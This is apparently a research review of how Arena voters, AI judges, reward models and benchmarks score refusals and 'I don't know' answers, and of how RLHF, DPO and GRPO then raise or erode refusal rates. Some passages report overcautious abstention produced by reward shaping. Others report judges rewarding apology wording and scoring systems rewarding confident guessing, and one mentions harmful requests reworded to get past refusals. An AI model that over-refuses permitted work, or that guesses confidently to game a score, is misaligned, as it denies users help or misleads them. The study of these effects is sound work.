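*AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* (Pasch, 2025) compares AI judges with people on a much larger set of real votes, the 49,938 Arena comparisons from Pasch's earlier work. GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B each saw the prompt and both responses, without the names of the models that wrote them, and chose a winner or declared a tie.

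The last two columns below, derived from Pasch's regressions, show how many percentage points a refusal loses relative to a standard answer when a tie counts as half a win. The regressions hold constant the length of both responses, their similarity to the prompt, and the type of response the opponent gave.

| Evaluator | Safety refusals: won / lost / tied | Technical refusals: won / lost / tied | Penalty, safety | Penalty, technical |
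|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena voters | 8 / 51 / 41% | 16 / 46 / 39% | 30 | 18 |
| GPT-4o | 31 / 50 / 19% | 27 / 59 / 14% | 9 | 19 |
| Llama 3 70B | 27 / 58 / 15% | 24 / 66 / 9% | 20 | 27 |

Safety refusals won almost four times as often with GPT-4o as with voters, but this overstates the difference because the AI judges declared far fewer ties in general. Voters called a tie in 31% of comparisons involving a standard answer, GPT-4o in 9% and Llama in 3%. Safety refusals lost about as often with GPT-4o (50%) as with voters (51%), so the overall difference is that GPT-4o declared fewer ties and more wins for the refusal.

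The penalty columns correct for this by averaging the fall in the win rate and the rise in the loss rate. For safety refusals, GPT-4o's win rate falls by 11.5 points and its loss rate rises by 6.4, an average of about 9. The voters' figures are 32.2 and 26.9, an average of about 30. After the correction, GPT-4o's penalty for safety refusals is still less than a third of the voters', and Llama's is about two-thirds.

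The AI judges did not show the same leniency towards technical refusals, which cite a missing ability or missing knowledge. GPT-4o penalised them about as much as voters did, and Llama penalised them more. Both judges were harder on technical refusals than on safety refusals, whereas voters were harder on safety refusals.

Pasch calls this a moderation bias and suggests, as an untested hypothesis, that it comes from safety training. Developers train models such as GPT-4o to treat refusing a sensitive request as good behaviour, and the models may apply the same standard when they judge responses.

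Another possible explanation is that the person who typed the request may resent the judgement implied by a safety refusal, while a third party, such as an AI judge or a paid annotator, may not. This fits better than the broader idea that third parties are more lenient because they lose nothing from a refusal, which should apply to technical refusals as well, and GPT-4o wasn't more lenient towards those. Asking paid annotators to judge the same pairs would help to separate the explanations. If they agreed with GPT-4o, the gap would have more to do with who asked the question than with any bias peculiar to AI judges.

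Pasch takes no position on whether the voters or the judges are right. Many of the Arena requests that models refused on safety grounds were harmless, which supports the voters' view, but a voter's annoyance at a refusal is not evidence that the request was safe to answer.

### Training data as a cause

Two versions of Zephyr-7B, alpha and beta, provide some evidence that preference data affects how models score refusals. According to Lambert and colleagues, the versions differ only in how the developers filtered one preference dataset. Alpha scored higher on RewardBench's safety prompts (74.3% against 61.0%), while beta scored higher on ordinary chat (95.3% against 91.6%).

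Lambert and colleagues link the safety gap to the removal of refusals from the data, but their sentence doesn't make clear whether the refusals were removed from alpha or beta. If it was beta, the refusals had probably been teaching the model to decline unsafe requests. If it was alpha, most of the removed refusals had probably been rejected responses, and removing them stopped the model from learning to avoid refusing. This matters to anyone cleaning a dataset, because the effect of removing refusals depends on whether they were mostly preferred or rejected.

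This comparison is the closest thing here to a controlled test of how training data affects refusal scores, but it involves only one pair of models. Model size also has an influence. Three Tulu 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, all trained on the same data, scored 73.3%, 78.2% and 83.9% on safety, respectively. The starting model probably matters too, as the HelpSteer2 results suggested.

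### Length, lists and vagueness

Refusals tend to be short, and answers to practical questions are often numbered lists. If reward models score responses higher for length or formatting, a refusal could get a lower score even if the model hasn't learned anything about refusals as such.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) measured preferences of this kind with pairs of answers meant to differ in only one feature. A language model rewrote an answer to add the feature, for example by padding it out, and then rewrote the result to remove the feature. Because the model had rewritten both versions, traces of rewriting couldn't explain a preference for one of them. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and the researchers compared the majority view with the choices of four reward models and three AI judges.

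The models chose the version formatted as a list in 89.5% of pairs and the longer version in 60.1%. Across five features, they disagreed with the human majority 39.4% of the time. Part of this seems to come from training data. In a sample of the dataset used to train all four reward models, the structured response was chosen in 65.5% of the pairs where only one response was structured. The reward models relied on such features more than people did. On the test pairs, the features had an average correlation of +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's.

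Bharadwaj and colleagues tested ordinary answers, so applying their findings to refusals is conjecture, and the results on refusals don't fit it well. A preference for length would rank direct refusals last, but several of the reward models in Zheng and colleagues' study ranked them first when the motive was malicious. In those models, something else outweighed any preference for length.

Vagueness is an even weaker explanation for the low scores that reward models give partial compliance. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that reward models scored vague answers *more* favorably than people did, and that their rankings differed from the human majority's in over half of the pairs testing vagueness. A general bias toward vague answers would have raised the scores for partial compliance. Two of the reward models in the two studies appear to be the same, since they share a base model and training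 data. But the vague answers tested were mostly replies to questions about language-processing research, and a reward model may score vagueness differently when a request looks dangerous.

Pasch controlled for length when comparing how AI judges and voters score refusals, and the gap between them remained. An increase of one standard deviation in length raised a response's win rate by 5.8 points with GPT-4o, compared with 10.8 with voters and 13.5 with Llama. So length can account for some of the penalty for short refusals, but it doesn't explain why GPT-4o rates safety refusals more favorably than people do.

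### Refusal wording as a shortcut

An AI judge may also respond to the words that refusals usually contain. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) tested this on 11 judges by adding "I'm sorry, as a chatbot I cannot respond to this" to the start of otherwise unchanged responses. In one example, the apology comes before the content the user asked for, a list of tweets promoting the chemtrail conspiracy theory.

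In the first test, each judge compared a response with a copy that had an apology added and decided which was safer. The content is otherwise identical, so the right verdict is a tie. The net preference below is the share of verdicts for the apologetic version minus the share for the original. In the second test, which was closer to normal use, the judges compared responses from two different models. The researchers added the apology to every response from one model and measured how much its win rate changed.

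| Judge | Net preference for the apologetic copy | Change in a model's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | +97 | +15 |
| GPT-4o | +83 | +13 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | +67 | +10 |
| Llama 3 70B | +66 | +6 |
| Mistral Large | +39 | +1 |
| Command R Plus | −2 | +1 |
| Command R | −49 | −8 |

Nine of the 11 judges strongly favoured the apologetic copy in the first test. The effect was much smaller in the second, where the responses differed in substance. In that test, the order in which a judge saw the two responses could matter more than the apology, shifting win rates by up to 29 points, and adding a fake source lowered them by up to 8. Neither rewording a response to make it longer nor ending it with an offer to help with something else, as refusals often do, moved win rates by more than 2 points.

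This is direct evidence that refusal wording can raise a safety rating even when the response doesn't refuse. It doesn't establish that wording explains Pasch's results. GPT-4o was both more swayed by the apology than Llama 3 70B and more lenient towards safety refusals, but two judges are too few to establish a pattern. Pasch also asked which response was better, while Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant asked which was safer. Technical refusals are a stronger reason to doubt that the apology explains the results, because they often begin with "I'm sorry" too, and GPT-4o rated them no more favorably than the voters did. If wording is part of the explanation, it would have to be wording about harm or ethics, which the experiment didn't vary.

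Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) report in *When Refusal Looks Safe* that safety classifiers, which label responses as harmful or harmless, can learn a similar shortcut from training data in which almost every refusal is labeled harmless. Neither of these experiments used the kind of reward model that scores responses during training, so it is still conjecture that those models score responses higher for apologizing. If they do, they could score refusals from recent OpenAI and Anthropic models too low, because those refusals hardly ever contain an apology.

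## How is "I don't know" scored against a wrong answer?

"I don't know" should score below a right answer and above a wrong one. But in the main experiment on this, people were less satisfied with "I don't know" than with either a right or a wrong answer. Most benchmarks give zero for both "I don't know" and a wrong answer, and reward models usually score a wrong answer lower when it begins with "I'm not entirely sure".

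### Right answers, wrong answers and no answer

In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 599 US adults each read 18 questions on subjects such as health, law and finance, with one response to each. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had written a correct and a fabricated answer to every question, and the researchers checked these answers against a reference answer.

The participants fell into five groups. One group saw nine correct answers, nine fabricated ones and no refusals. Two groups saw two refusals among the 18 responses, and the other two saw four. The refusal read "I'm unable to answer that question". For one of the two groups at each frequency, it also gave a reason, either that the system couldn't find enough relevant information or that it had found conflicting information. Participants rated their satisfaction with every response from 1 to 5. They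 also rated how accurate they thought each answer was.

| Group | Satisfaction: correct | Satisfaction: fabricated | Satisfaction: refusal | Perceived accuracy: correct | Perceived accuracy: fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No refusals | 3.78 | 2.97 | – | 3.98 | 3.06 |
| Two refusals, no reason | 3.75 | 2.98 | 1.23 | 3.86 | 3.06 |
| Two refusals, with reason | 3.77 | 2.99 | 1.91 | 3.89 | 3.05 |
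| Four refusals, no reason | 3.75 | 3.03 | 1.24 | 3.92 | 3.11 |
| Four refusals, with reason | 3.78 | 3.09 | 1.41 | 3.91 | 3.16 |

Participants scored fabricated answers 0.7 to 0.8 points below correct ones, and refusals 1.1 to 1.8 points below fabricated ones. They therefore penalized a refusal more than a false answer.

The refusals without a reason scored near the bottom of the scale. They also left it unclear whether the system lacked knowledge or was following a rule, so the refusals with a reason are the better test of "I don't know". Giving a reason raised satisfaction by 0.68 points when refusals were rare, but by only 0.18 when they were frequent, which was not statistically significant. Zheng and colleagues also found that a reason reduces the penalty for refusing but doesn't eliminate it, though their participants didn't see refusals at different frequencies.

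Nahar and colleagues stress that participants preferred fabricated answers to refusals, even though they rated the fabricated answers as less accurate than correct ones. But the average accuracy rating for fabricated answers was about 3.1, slightly above the middle of the scale. Participants had doubts about these answers but probably believed many of them. The result shows that people prefer a doubtful answer to none, but not that they prefer an answer they know is false.

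The choice of questions probably made the refusals look worse. The researchers left out obscure topics, so a participant could reasonably expect a competent assistant to answer. "I don't know" might do better on a question that sounds hard.

Refusals had little effect on how participants rated the system overall. Participants also scored it on 13 items, such as how competent and trustworthy it seemed, and the five groups didn't differ significantly. However, people with a strong need for definite answers rated the system that never refused 0.41 points higher on a five-point scale. Refusing also didn't make the system's answers seem more accurate to participants than those of a system that always answered.

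Users penalise refusals much more when they rate single responses than when they rate the whole system. This matters for training because a reward model scores one response at a time. A developer who collected only single-response ratings would conclude that users strongly object to refusals, even though refusals barely change what most users think of the product.

Nahar and colleagues suggest that RLHF could turn such preferences into a reward for guessing, but they didn't test this. Their participants rated satisfaction and labelled no training data. The participants never saw a refusal beside a fabricated answer to the same question, as an annotator would. An annotator who saw both and was told to check facts might choose the refusal.

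Arena voters compare responses side by side, and they rarely prefer technical refusals, which include admissions of not knowing, to standard answers. But Pasch didn't record which of the competing answers were wrong.

### Why guessing pays on a test

Benchmarks can push models towards guessing even when no human preference is involved. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare language models to students in an exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. If p is the probability that the model's best guess is right, then

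expected score for guessing = p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

expected score for "I don't know" = 0

A model that is 30% sure of an answer gains 0.3 points on average by guessing instead of saying "I don't know". Guessing never lowers the expected score, and the two options tie only when the guess is certain to be wrong. In an extreme case, a model with no idea of someone's birthday has about one chance in 365 of guessing it. Over 365 such questions, it can expect to gain one point and make 364 false statements, which the benchmark doesn't penalize.

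Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

The same paper also reviews how ten popular benchmarks score abstentions. Nine give them no credit, so an abstention scores the same as a wrong answer. The tenth, WildBench, is the only one that resembles the AI judges in the previous section. It has a language model grade responses from 1 to 10, and its rubric suggests that "I don't know" could score lower than a fair answer containing made-up facts.

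Grading by accuracy alone can rank a model above one that makes far fewer errors. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the later *Nature* version of the paper, gives an example from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answers nearly all of them and gets more than three-quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini makes far fewer errors because it often abstains, but its accuracy is slightly lower.

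OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the research for general readers, argues that accuracy will never reach 100%, even if models learn more or search the web, because some questions have no answer that anyone could find. For those questions, a benchmark that ignores errors still favours a guess over "I don't know".

The arithmetic is sound, and it also applies to any training reward that gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for everything else. It is less certain how much benchmarks contribute to false answers. Kalai and colleagues argue, plausibly, that developers choose data, methods and models partly by benchmark scores, but they don't measure how large the effect is.

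### The confidence at which an answer pays

Suppose instead that a wrong answer costs L points, while a right one still earns 1 and "I don't know" still earns 0. The expected score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) × L

Answering pays when this is above zero:

p > L / (1 + L)

To make models answer only when they are more than t confident, a test designer sets L = t / (1 − t). A threshold of 50% requires a penalty of 1, a threshold of 75% a penalty of 3, and a threshold of 90% a penalty of 9. (The 2025 paper prints a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, which must be a slip, and the *Nature* version has 3.)

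In an invented example, two models take a 100-question test and both answer 60 questions correctly. One model abstains on the remaining 40, while the other guesses on all 40 and gets 4 right.

| Penalty for an error | Confidence needed to answer | Cautious model | Guessing model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Any | 60 | 64 |
| 1 | 50% | 60 | 28 |
| 3 | 75% | 60 | −44 |
| 9 | 90% | 60 | −260 |

The guessing model scores higher only when an error scores the same as an abstention. A designer can create the same incentives without negative scores by giving 1 point for a correct answer, t points for an abstention and 0 for an error. If "I don't know" earns 0.75 points, guessing has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the model is more than 75% confident.

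Kalai and colleagues don't think any single threshold suits every question, because a made-up acronym does less harm than a wrong capacity limit for a lift. They propose stating the scoring rule in the question, so that a model can guess when a wrong answer carries no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high.

In the *Nature* paper, Kalai and colleagues tried this on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They also gave each model a simple way to catch its own errors, which was to answer twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. Without a stated rule, this reduced errors but also reduced accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. With the rule stated, models that used the check scored higher at every penalty, including zero. (At zero, where abstaining made no sense, the model picked the better of its two answers instead.)

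Without the check, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, even though the question included the penalty. Replying "I don't know" to every question would have scored higher. So stating the penalty doesn't by itself stop a model from overrating its own answers.

The same reasoning works for any reward. If a right answer earns R, a wrong one W and an abstention A, answering pays when

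p > (A − W) / (R − W)

The satisfaction ratings from the group that saw rare refusals with a reason give a confidence threshold for answering of (1.91 − 2.99) / (3.77 − 2.99), or about −1.4. A probability can't be negative, so a model trained to maximise these ratings should answer every question, including those where it is certain to be wrong. For "I don't know" to score better than answering whenever confidence is below 50%, it would have to be rated about 3.4 instead of 1.91. These ratings therefore discourage abstention more than an ordinary benchmark does, since the benchmark scores abstentions the same as errors.

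This is an illustration rather than a forecast, because satisfaction ratings are not reward scores. But it shows why the order of the three responses matters. Kalai and colleagues note that OpenAI's stated ranking puts a correct answer first, no answer second and a wrong answer last. The participants put no answer last. Any reward that follows OpenAI's order has a threshold somewhere between 0 and 100%.

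### Reward models and hedged answers

A hedged answer, which includes a warning that it may be wrong, falls between a blunt answer and an abstention. Tests of hedged answers show how reward models score an admission of uncertainty, even though a hedge is not a refusal.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on four sets of questions. They worded each answer in two ways: "The answer is…" and "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is…". A good reward model should rank a blunt right answer first, then a hedged right answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a blunt wrong answer last.

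The table shows how often the hedged version of a wrong answer scored higher than the blunt version. Ideally, every figure would be 100%.

| Reward model | School maths | MMLU (exam questions) | PlausibleQA (factual questions) | BigBench (mixed tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 26.7% | 37.6% | 31.2% | 38.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 1.8% | 2.9% | 6.0% | 10.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 3.3% | 6.1% | 23.9% | 16.8% |
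| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 5.6% | 28.3% | 62.6% | 8.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.7% | 2.4% | 8.3% | 10.0% |

In 19 of the 20 cases, the reward model usually preferred the blunt wrong answer. The model in the bottom row, which leads RewardBench 2, shows that a reward model can be very good at scoring safety refusals and still score a confident error above a cautious one at least nine times in ten.

The reward models were also less accurate at ranking a right answer above wrong ones when only the right answer was hedged. Their accuracy fell by 22.6 percentage points on average, with drops ranging from 9.4 points for DeBERTa, an older model, to 30.6 for the smallest Skywork model.

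It would make sense for a reward model to prefer blunt answers only when it can tell they are right. To test whether models do this, Fein and colleagues separated the questions whose unhedged answers each model ranked correctly from those it ranked incorrectly. On the exam questions, Skywork-Llama-8B preferred the blunt version of the right answer 99.7% of the time when it had ranked the answers correctly and 98.6% when it hadn't, so its preference barely depended on how well it could judge the answer.

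Length is an unlikely explanation. The hedge adds a few words, and DeBERTa strongly favors longer answers, yet it usually scored the shorter, blunt version higher.

The bias against hedging seems to have a fairly simple representation inside the models. Fein and colleagues averaged each model's activations separately over hedged and blunt answers, took the difference as the direction that represents hedging, and removed that direction before the model computed its score. On the exam questions, Skywork-Llama-8B then preferred the blunt right answer 65% of the time when it had ranked the answers correctly and 34% of the time when it hadn't. So the model had some information about its own reliability, but the bias against hedging had masked it.

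*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) had earlier found a similar bias with explicit confidence scores. It attached different scores to identical responses from RewardBench. Reward models consistently preferred the version with the higher stated confidence, whether the dataset had labelled the response as chosen or rejected.

Human labels are one likely source of this bias. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) examined preference datasets in *Relying on the Unreliable* and found that annotators were biased against expressions of uncertainty. Annotation guidelines only partly protect against it. HelpSteer2's guidelines, for example, favour uncertainty when a question has no definite answer, but the questions in these tests have one.

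Fein and colleagues didn't test outright abstentions, so their results on hedged answers only suggest how reward models would score "I don't know". A reward model that marks down hedged answers would probably mark down abstentions at least as much, because a hedged answer still contains something that may be right. But some reward models have also learned to prefer refusals of harmful requests, and that preference could extend to abstentions.

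### When the score favours abstaining

A reward can also encourage too much abstention. In *Reward Shaping for Robust Refusal in Small Language Models*, Rajapakse and de Rijke (2026) trained a three-billion-parameter Llama model to answer questions from provided documents. If the documents didn't contain the answer, the correct response was a fixed "no answer" label. A correct response, including a correct "no answer", received a bonus, and any other response received a penalty of the same size.

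A standard version of this training raised correct abstentions from 63% to 95% of the unanswerable questions. It also raised wrong abstentions from 10% to 36% of the questions that the documents did answer. On StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions whose answers often have to be inferred, wrong abstentions rose from 9% to 64%. Adding a reward for reasoning relevant to the question lowered the average rate of wrong abstentions to 28%, still well above the original 10%.

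The reward may explain part of this. If u is the probability that the documents lack the answer and p is the probability that the model's best answer is right, abstaining has the higher expected reward whenever u is greater than p. Suppose the answer is missing 40% of the time, and the model finds it half the time when it is there. Then p is 30%, so the model does best by always abstaining, even though the documents contain the answer to 60% of the questions. Weaker models have a lower p, so abstaining becomes their best choice at a lower u, and the result may not hold for larger models.

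### How this differs from a safety refusal

A person who learns that an answer was false will usually agree that "I don't know" would have been better. But someone who asks how to open a lock and is refused won't come to prefer the refusal after learning that the instructions were accurate, and if anything will want the instructions more.

At the end of their sessions, Nahar and colleagues asked participants to rate several statements out of 5. The statement that it is more ethical for an AI system to refuse than to risk giving false information averaged 4.12. A statement about feeling reassured when a system admits its limits averaged 3.72, and "I would rather get some answer from AI systems than no answer at all" averaged only 3.03. The same participants had just rated their satisfaction with refusals between 1.2 and 1.9.

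But these are general attitudes, and people easily endorse honesty in the abstract. A more direct test would be to tell participants which answers were fabricated and ask them to rate everything again.

To study what changes when errors are penalized, Zhou and colleagues had participants play a game in which they saw difficult questions about capital cities and chose between relying on an AI's answer and looking it up. Relying on a right answer gained a point, relying on a wrong one lost a point, and looking it up scored zero. Kalai and colleagues' rule has the same payoffs when its penalty is 1, but in this game the user loses the point instead of the model.

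In a preliminary round without points, 25 people saw only the opening words of each answer. They chose to look up about 90% of the answers that began with a hedge. They relied on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on answers that began with something like "I'm certain". People took the absence of a hedge as a sign of confidence, so a reward model that discourages hedging removes a warning that users act on.

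In a trivia game run by Zhou and colleagues, some participants used an AI that gave five confident wrong answers in the first 20 questions. They scored lower than participants whose AI hedged its wrong answers and sounded sure of its right ones, and they still scored lower in later rounds, after the AI's wording had become reliable again. The groups were small and the game used one kind of trivia, but the result suggests that confident errors harm users beyond the wrong answers themselves.

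Developers can correct many labels on abstentions by checking facts. An annotator who discovers that the fluent answer is false has a reason to choose "I don't know" instead, even under guidelines that put helpfulness first. If the answer turns out to be right, the annotator should mark "I don't know" as worse. Checking facts helps much less with labels on safety refusals, because annotators can agree on exactly what a response says and still disagree about whether the assistant should say it.

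## How does a lower score change what the model learns to do?

Under the standard training objective, a modest refusal penalty is enough to make refusals almost disappear. If annotators choose the answer over the refusal four times in five, the best policy at a common setting of the KL penalty refuses about once in a million responses, even if the model refused half the time before training. Real training usually stops well short of that optimum, but the effect can still be large. In one 2026 experiment, a small model's refusals of harmful requests fell from about 89% to about 57% after training on general preference data. Rewards for harmlessness have the opposite effect, and they made some early assistants refuse too much.

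### The best policy under a KL penalty

The reinforcement learning stage maximises the average score minus β times the policy's divergence from the starting model. Korbak and colleagues (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, give the policy that does this best:

π*(y|x) = π_start(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. In Bayesian terms, the starting model is the prior and the reward is the evidence that updates it. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes the proof, which takes three lines. For a single prompt, with averages taken over the policy's own responses, the objective is

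J = average of [r − β · log(π / π_start)]

= β · average of [log(π_start · exp(r/β) / π)]

= β · log Z − β · KL(π‖π*)

The last step works because π_start · exp(r/β) equals Z · π*. Training can't change Z, and a KL divergence is zero when two distributions match and positive otherwise, so J is highest when π equals π*. This holds whatever the source of the scores, and *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) states the same result for rewards based on human preferences and for automatic checks of correctness.

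Now suppose that every refusal of a prompt scores Δ below every answer. Dividing the formula for refusals by the formula for answers cancels Z and leaves

odds of refusing after training = odds before training / exp(Δ/β)

When annotators choose the answer 80% of the time, the Bradley–Terry gap is ln 4, and exp(Δ/β) is 4 to the power 1/β.

| β | Odds of refusing divided by | Refusals, starting from 50% | Refusals, starting from 99% |
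|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 20% | 96% |
| 0.5 | 16 | 6% | 86% |
| 0.1 | 1,048,576 | 0.0001% | 0.009% |

At β = 1, a model that initially refused 50% of the time ends up refusing 20% of the time, which is how often the annotators chose the refusal. A smaller β exaggerates the majority's preference, and at β = 0.1 the model almost never refuses.

Training also amplifies the effect of choices made while cleaning the data. In the Arena votes, safety refusals scored 0.92 below their typical opponent if a tie counts as half a win and 1.85 below if ties are left out. At β = 0.5, a model that starts by refusing half the time would end up refusing 14% of the time with the first gap and 2% with the second.

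The KL penalty does so little to preserve refusals because dropping them adds only a small penalty. A model that refuses half the time can stop refusing altogether by doubling the probability of each of its answers, which gives a divergence of only ln 2, or 0.69. At β = 0.1, the penalty is 0.07, while the average score rises by 0.69.

Refusals don't all score the same, and at a low β the policy keeps mainly the best-scoring kind. Suppose half of a model's responses are refusals. Nine in ten of these are flat and score 1.39 below an answer, while the tenth gives a reason and scores 0.5 below. At β = 0.1, refusals fall to about 0.07% of responses, and nearly all of those left give a reason.

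### Why real training ends up somewhere else

All of this describes the optimum, which real training may not reach because developers run a limited number of steps. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that an explicit KL penalty often changes little compared with stopping once the divergence reaches a set limit. At the β of 0.001 that Bai and colleagues used, a score gap of 0.01 would divide the odds of refusing by about 22,000 at the optimum, so how much their assistants refused probably depended a good deal on when training stopped.

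Direct preference optimization (DPO) has the same ideal optimum and can also miss it. Its loss depends on the gap between the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses, so training can lower both probabilities as long as the rejected one falls faster. The lost probability then goes to a response that appears nowhere in the data.

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) produced this effect in *Unintentional Unalignment* with a single prompt and one-word replies. When they trained models to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "Yes" often rose sharply. In OLMo-1B, a small model, the probability of the preferred "No" dropped from 0.85 to as low as 0.01.

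They then used DPO to teach Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe prompts, but its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Most of the drop came from pairs whose two responses had similar internal representations in the model, and filtering out those pairs prevented it. Two differently worded refusals of the same request would probably be such a pair. A developer therefore can't assume that training on data favouring refusals will make a model refuse more often.

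### When a request may or may not be harmful

A policy often can't tell who is asking. The parent who wants to read a daughter's messages in secret may have a six-year-old or a twenty-six-year-old, and the text of the request is the same. Let q be the share of harmful requests among those that look alike to the policy. If refusing gains b when the request is harmful and loses a when it isn't, the average gain from refusing is

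q · b − (1 − q) · a

which is positive only when

q > a / (a + b)

With a = 1.39 and b = 0.5, the threshold is 1.39/1.89, or about 0.74. The policy gains by refusing only if at least roughly three in four such requests are harmful. The next table combines this with the KL penalty for a model that initially refuses half the time.

| Share of requests that are harmful (q) | Refusals at β = 0.5 | Refusals at β = 0.1 |
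|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6% | 0.0001% |
| 50% | 29% | 1% |
| 70% | 47% | 34% |
| 80% | 56% | 77% |
| 90% | 65% | 96% |
| 100% | 73% | 99% |

With a strong KL penalty, the policy shifts gradually from answering to refusing. With a weak one, it nearly always answers below the threshold and nearly always refuses above it, so a small error in assessing a request can flip the response.

If b is negative, the policy loses by refusing harmful requests as well as harmless ones, so no value of q is high enough to justify refusing, even certainty that the user means harm. Labels based purely on helpfulness can easily make b negative. In the Arena votes, safety refusals lost about four times as often as they won even on flagged prompts, which corresponds to a b of about −1.36. This figure is rough because some flagged prompts were surely harmless, but the negative sign is hard to doubt.

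### Refusals that the model hardly ever samples

In reinforcement learning, the policy learns only from responses that it generates. Take the simplest possible policy, with one adjustable number that sets the log-odds of refusing. If p is the current probability of a refusal, the average push on that number is

p · (1 − p) · (score of a refusal − score of an answer)

When the policy's probability of refusing, p, is 50%, the factor multiplying the score difference is 0.25. At 1% it is about 0.01, and at 0.1% about 0.001. A policy that almost never refuses therefore gets almost no signal about refusing, even if a refusal would score much better.

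Sampling also makes it harder for the model to learn from the scores of rare refusals. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a popular training algorithm, samples several responses to each prompt and compares each score with the group's average. If the model refuses 1% of the time, only about 8% of groups of eight will contain a refusal. The other 92% provide no information about how a refusal would have scored.

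A penalty on refusals can keep affecting the policy after the reward model is fixed. Suppose a developer finds that the reward model has been giving low scores to refusals of dangerous requests and corrects it. If the policy now refuses only once in a million responses, training will hardly ever produce a refusal for the corrected reward model to score highly.

Developers then have to supply examples of refusals for the model to imitate. *CHASE* (2026) describes a project that used GRPO to train a model to refuse harmful requests that had been reworded to get past its refusals. The model began to refuse some of them, but not reliably. The researchers collected its successful refusals and fine-tuned it to imitate them. When none of the model's sampled responses to a prompt was a refusal, they had another language model write one.

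DPO doesn't need the policy to sample a refusal, because the dataset already contains one, but a low starting probability of refusing can still make it fail. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), a report on a small Brazilian-Portuguese model, describes three failed attempts to stop the model complying with harmful requests. One attempt used pairs that each contained a good refusal and a harmful response the model had actually given. The training metrics were nearly perfect, yet the model refused none of 16 held-out requests. Sixteen requests are too few to rule out a modest improvement, since a model that refuses 10% of the time would refuse none of them in about one in five such tests.

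The metrics may not match the model's behaviour because DPO counts a pair as correct when the refusal's probability has grown by a larger factor than the harmful response's. A refusal that was very unlikely before training can still be very unlikely after its probability has grown a thousandfold.

Pushing a model harder to refuse can also have side effects. The developers of Index, another family of small models, first used refusals written by people as the chosen responses. According to the *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026), the model was very unlikely to produce these texts itself, and training towards them inflated its refusal rate and made it forget other skills. When the developers instead instructed the model to refuse and used the refusals it wrote, it learned to decline unsafe requests without these problems.

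### When training isn't about safety at all

The formula for the best policy treats every prompt separately. If the reward never scores responses to a harmful request, the best policy for that request is the starting policy. But a single set of weights produces the responses to all prompts, so a change that raises the score on one kind of prompt can also change the responses to others.

Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, tracked refusals through this kind of training. They trained copies of an early checkpoint of OLMo-2-1B, an open model with a billion parameters, on a further 500 million tokens of text. One copy was trained on ordinary web text and another on harmful scenarios with critiques of unsafe replies. All copies then went through the same fine-tuning on 100,000 example conversations, some of which taught refusal. After fine-tuning, the web copy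 refused 89.5% of harmful requests and the safety copy 88.2%, averaged over three test sets.

Lu and colleagues next trained both copies with DPO at β = 0.1 on 60,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a general dataset labeled by an AI judge. They also trained on human votes from Chatbot Arena, and used GRPO on two kinds of arithmetic problem, rewarding correct answers. The table shows the change in refusals of harmful requests, in percentage points.

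| Training | Web copy | Safety copy |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, UltraFeedback | −32.2 | −24.0 |
| DPO, Arena votes | −9.1 | −6.8 |
| GRPO, greatest common divisors | −16.9 | −6.1 |
| GRPO, reaching a target number | −18.2 | −10.5 |

Refusals fell in every case. The web copy's refusals fell by only 12 points on AdvBench, which consists of harmful instructions, but by 52 on the unsafe prompts in XSTest. A lower learning rate made the drops smaller. The same DPO recipe also reduced refusals in a second model family, from 84.3% to 59.0% for the web copy of Pythia-1B.

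The arithmetic training contained no harmful requests, so it could not have penalized refusing them, yet refusals in the web copy still dropped by 17 or 18 points. A good part of the loss under UltraFeedback may therefore be ordinary forgetting rather than a learned refusal penalty. The Arena result supports the same interpretation. Refusals lose heavily in Arena votes, but training on those votes did far less damage to either copy than training on UltraFeedback. Repeating the UltraFeedback run without any pairs that contain a refusal would be a cleaner test.

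The early checkpoint had seen only 49 billion tokens, which may also explain part of the losses. When Lu and colleagues repeated the DPO run from a checkpoint trained on about 4 trillion tokens, the model still refused about 85% of harmful requests. They measured refusals by searching for stock phrases, but a trained classifier agreed with this method on 97–99% of responses, so the measurement is probably sound.

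*Safety Mid-Training* (Zhao, Jiang et al., 2026) compared GRPO on 5,000 general prompts with GRPO on 5,000 prompts split between general and safety data. When training started from the base model Qwen3-4B, the general-only version finished 13.2 points lower on safety, measured as the share of harmful requests and attacks that failed. The gap was 1.4 points when training started from a version of the model that had first learned to reason about safety alongside general tasks. These figures compare finished models, so they show the effect of leaving out the safety reward but don't measure how far refusals fell during training.

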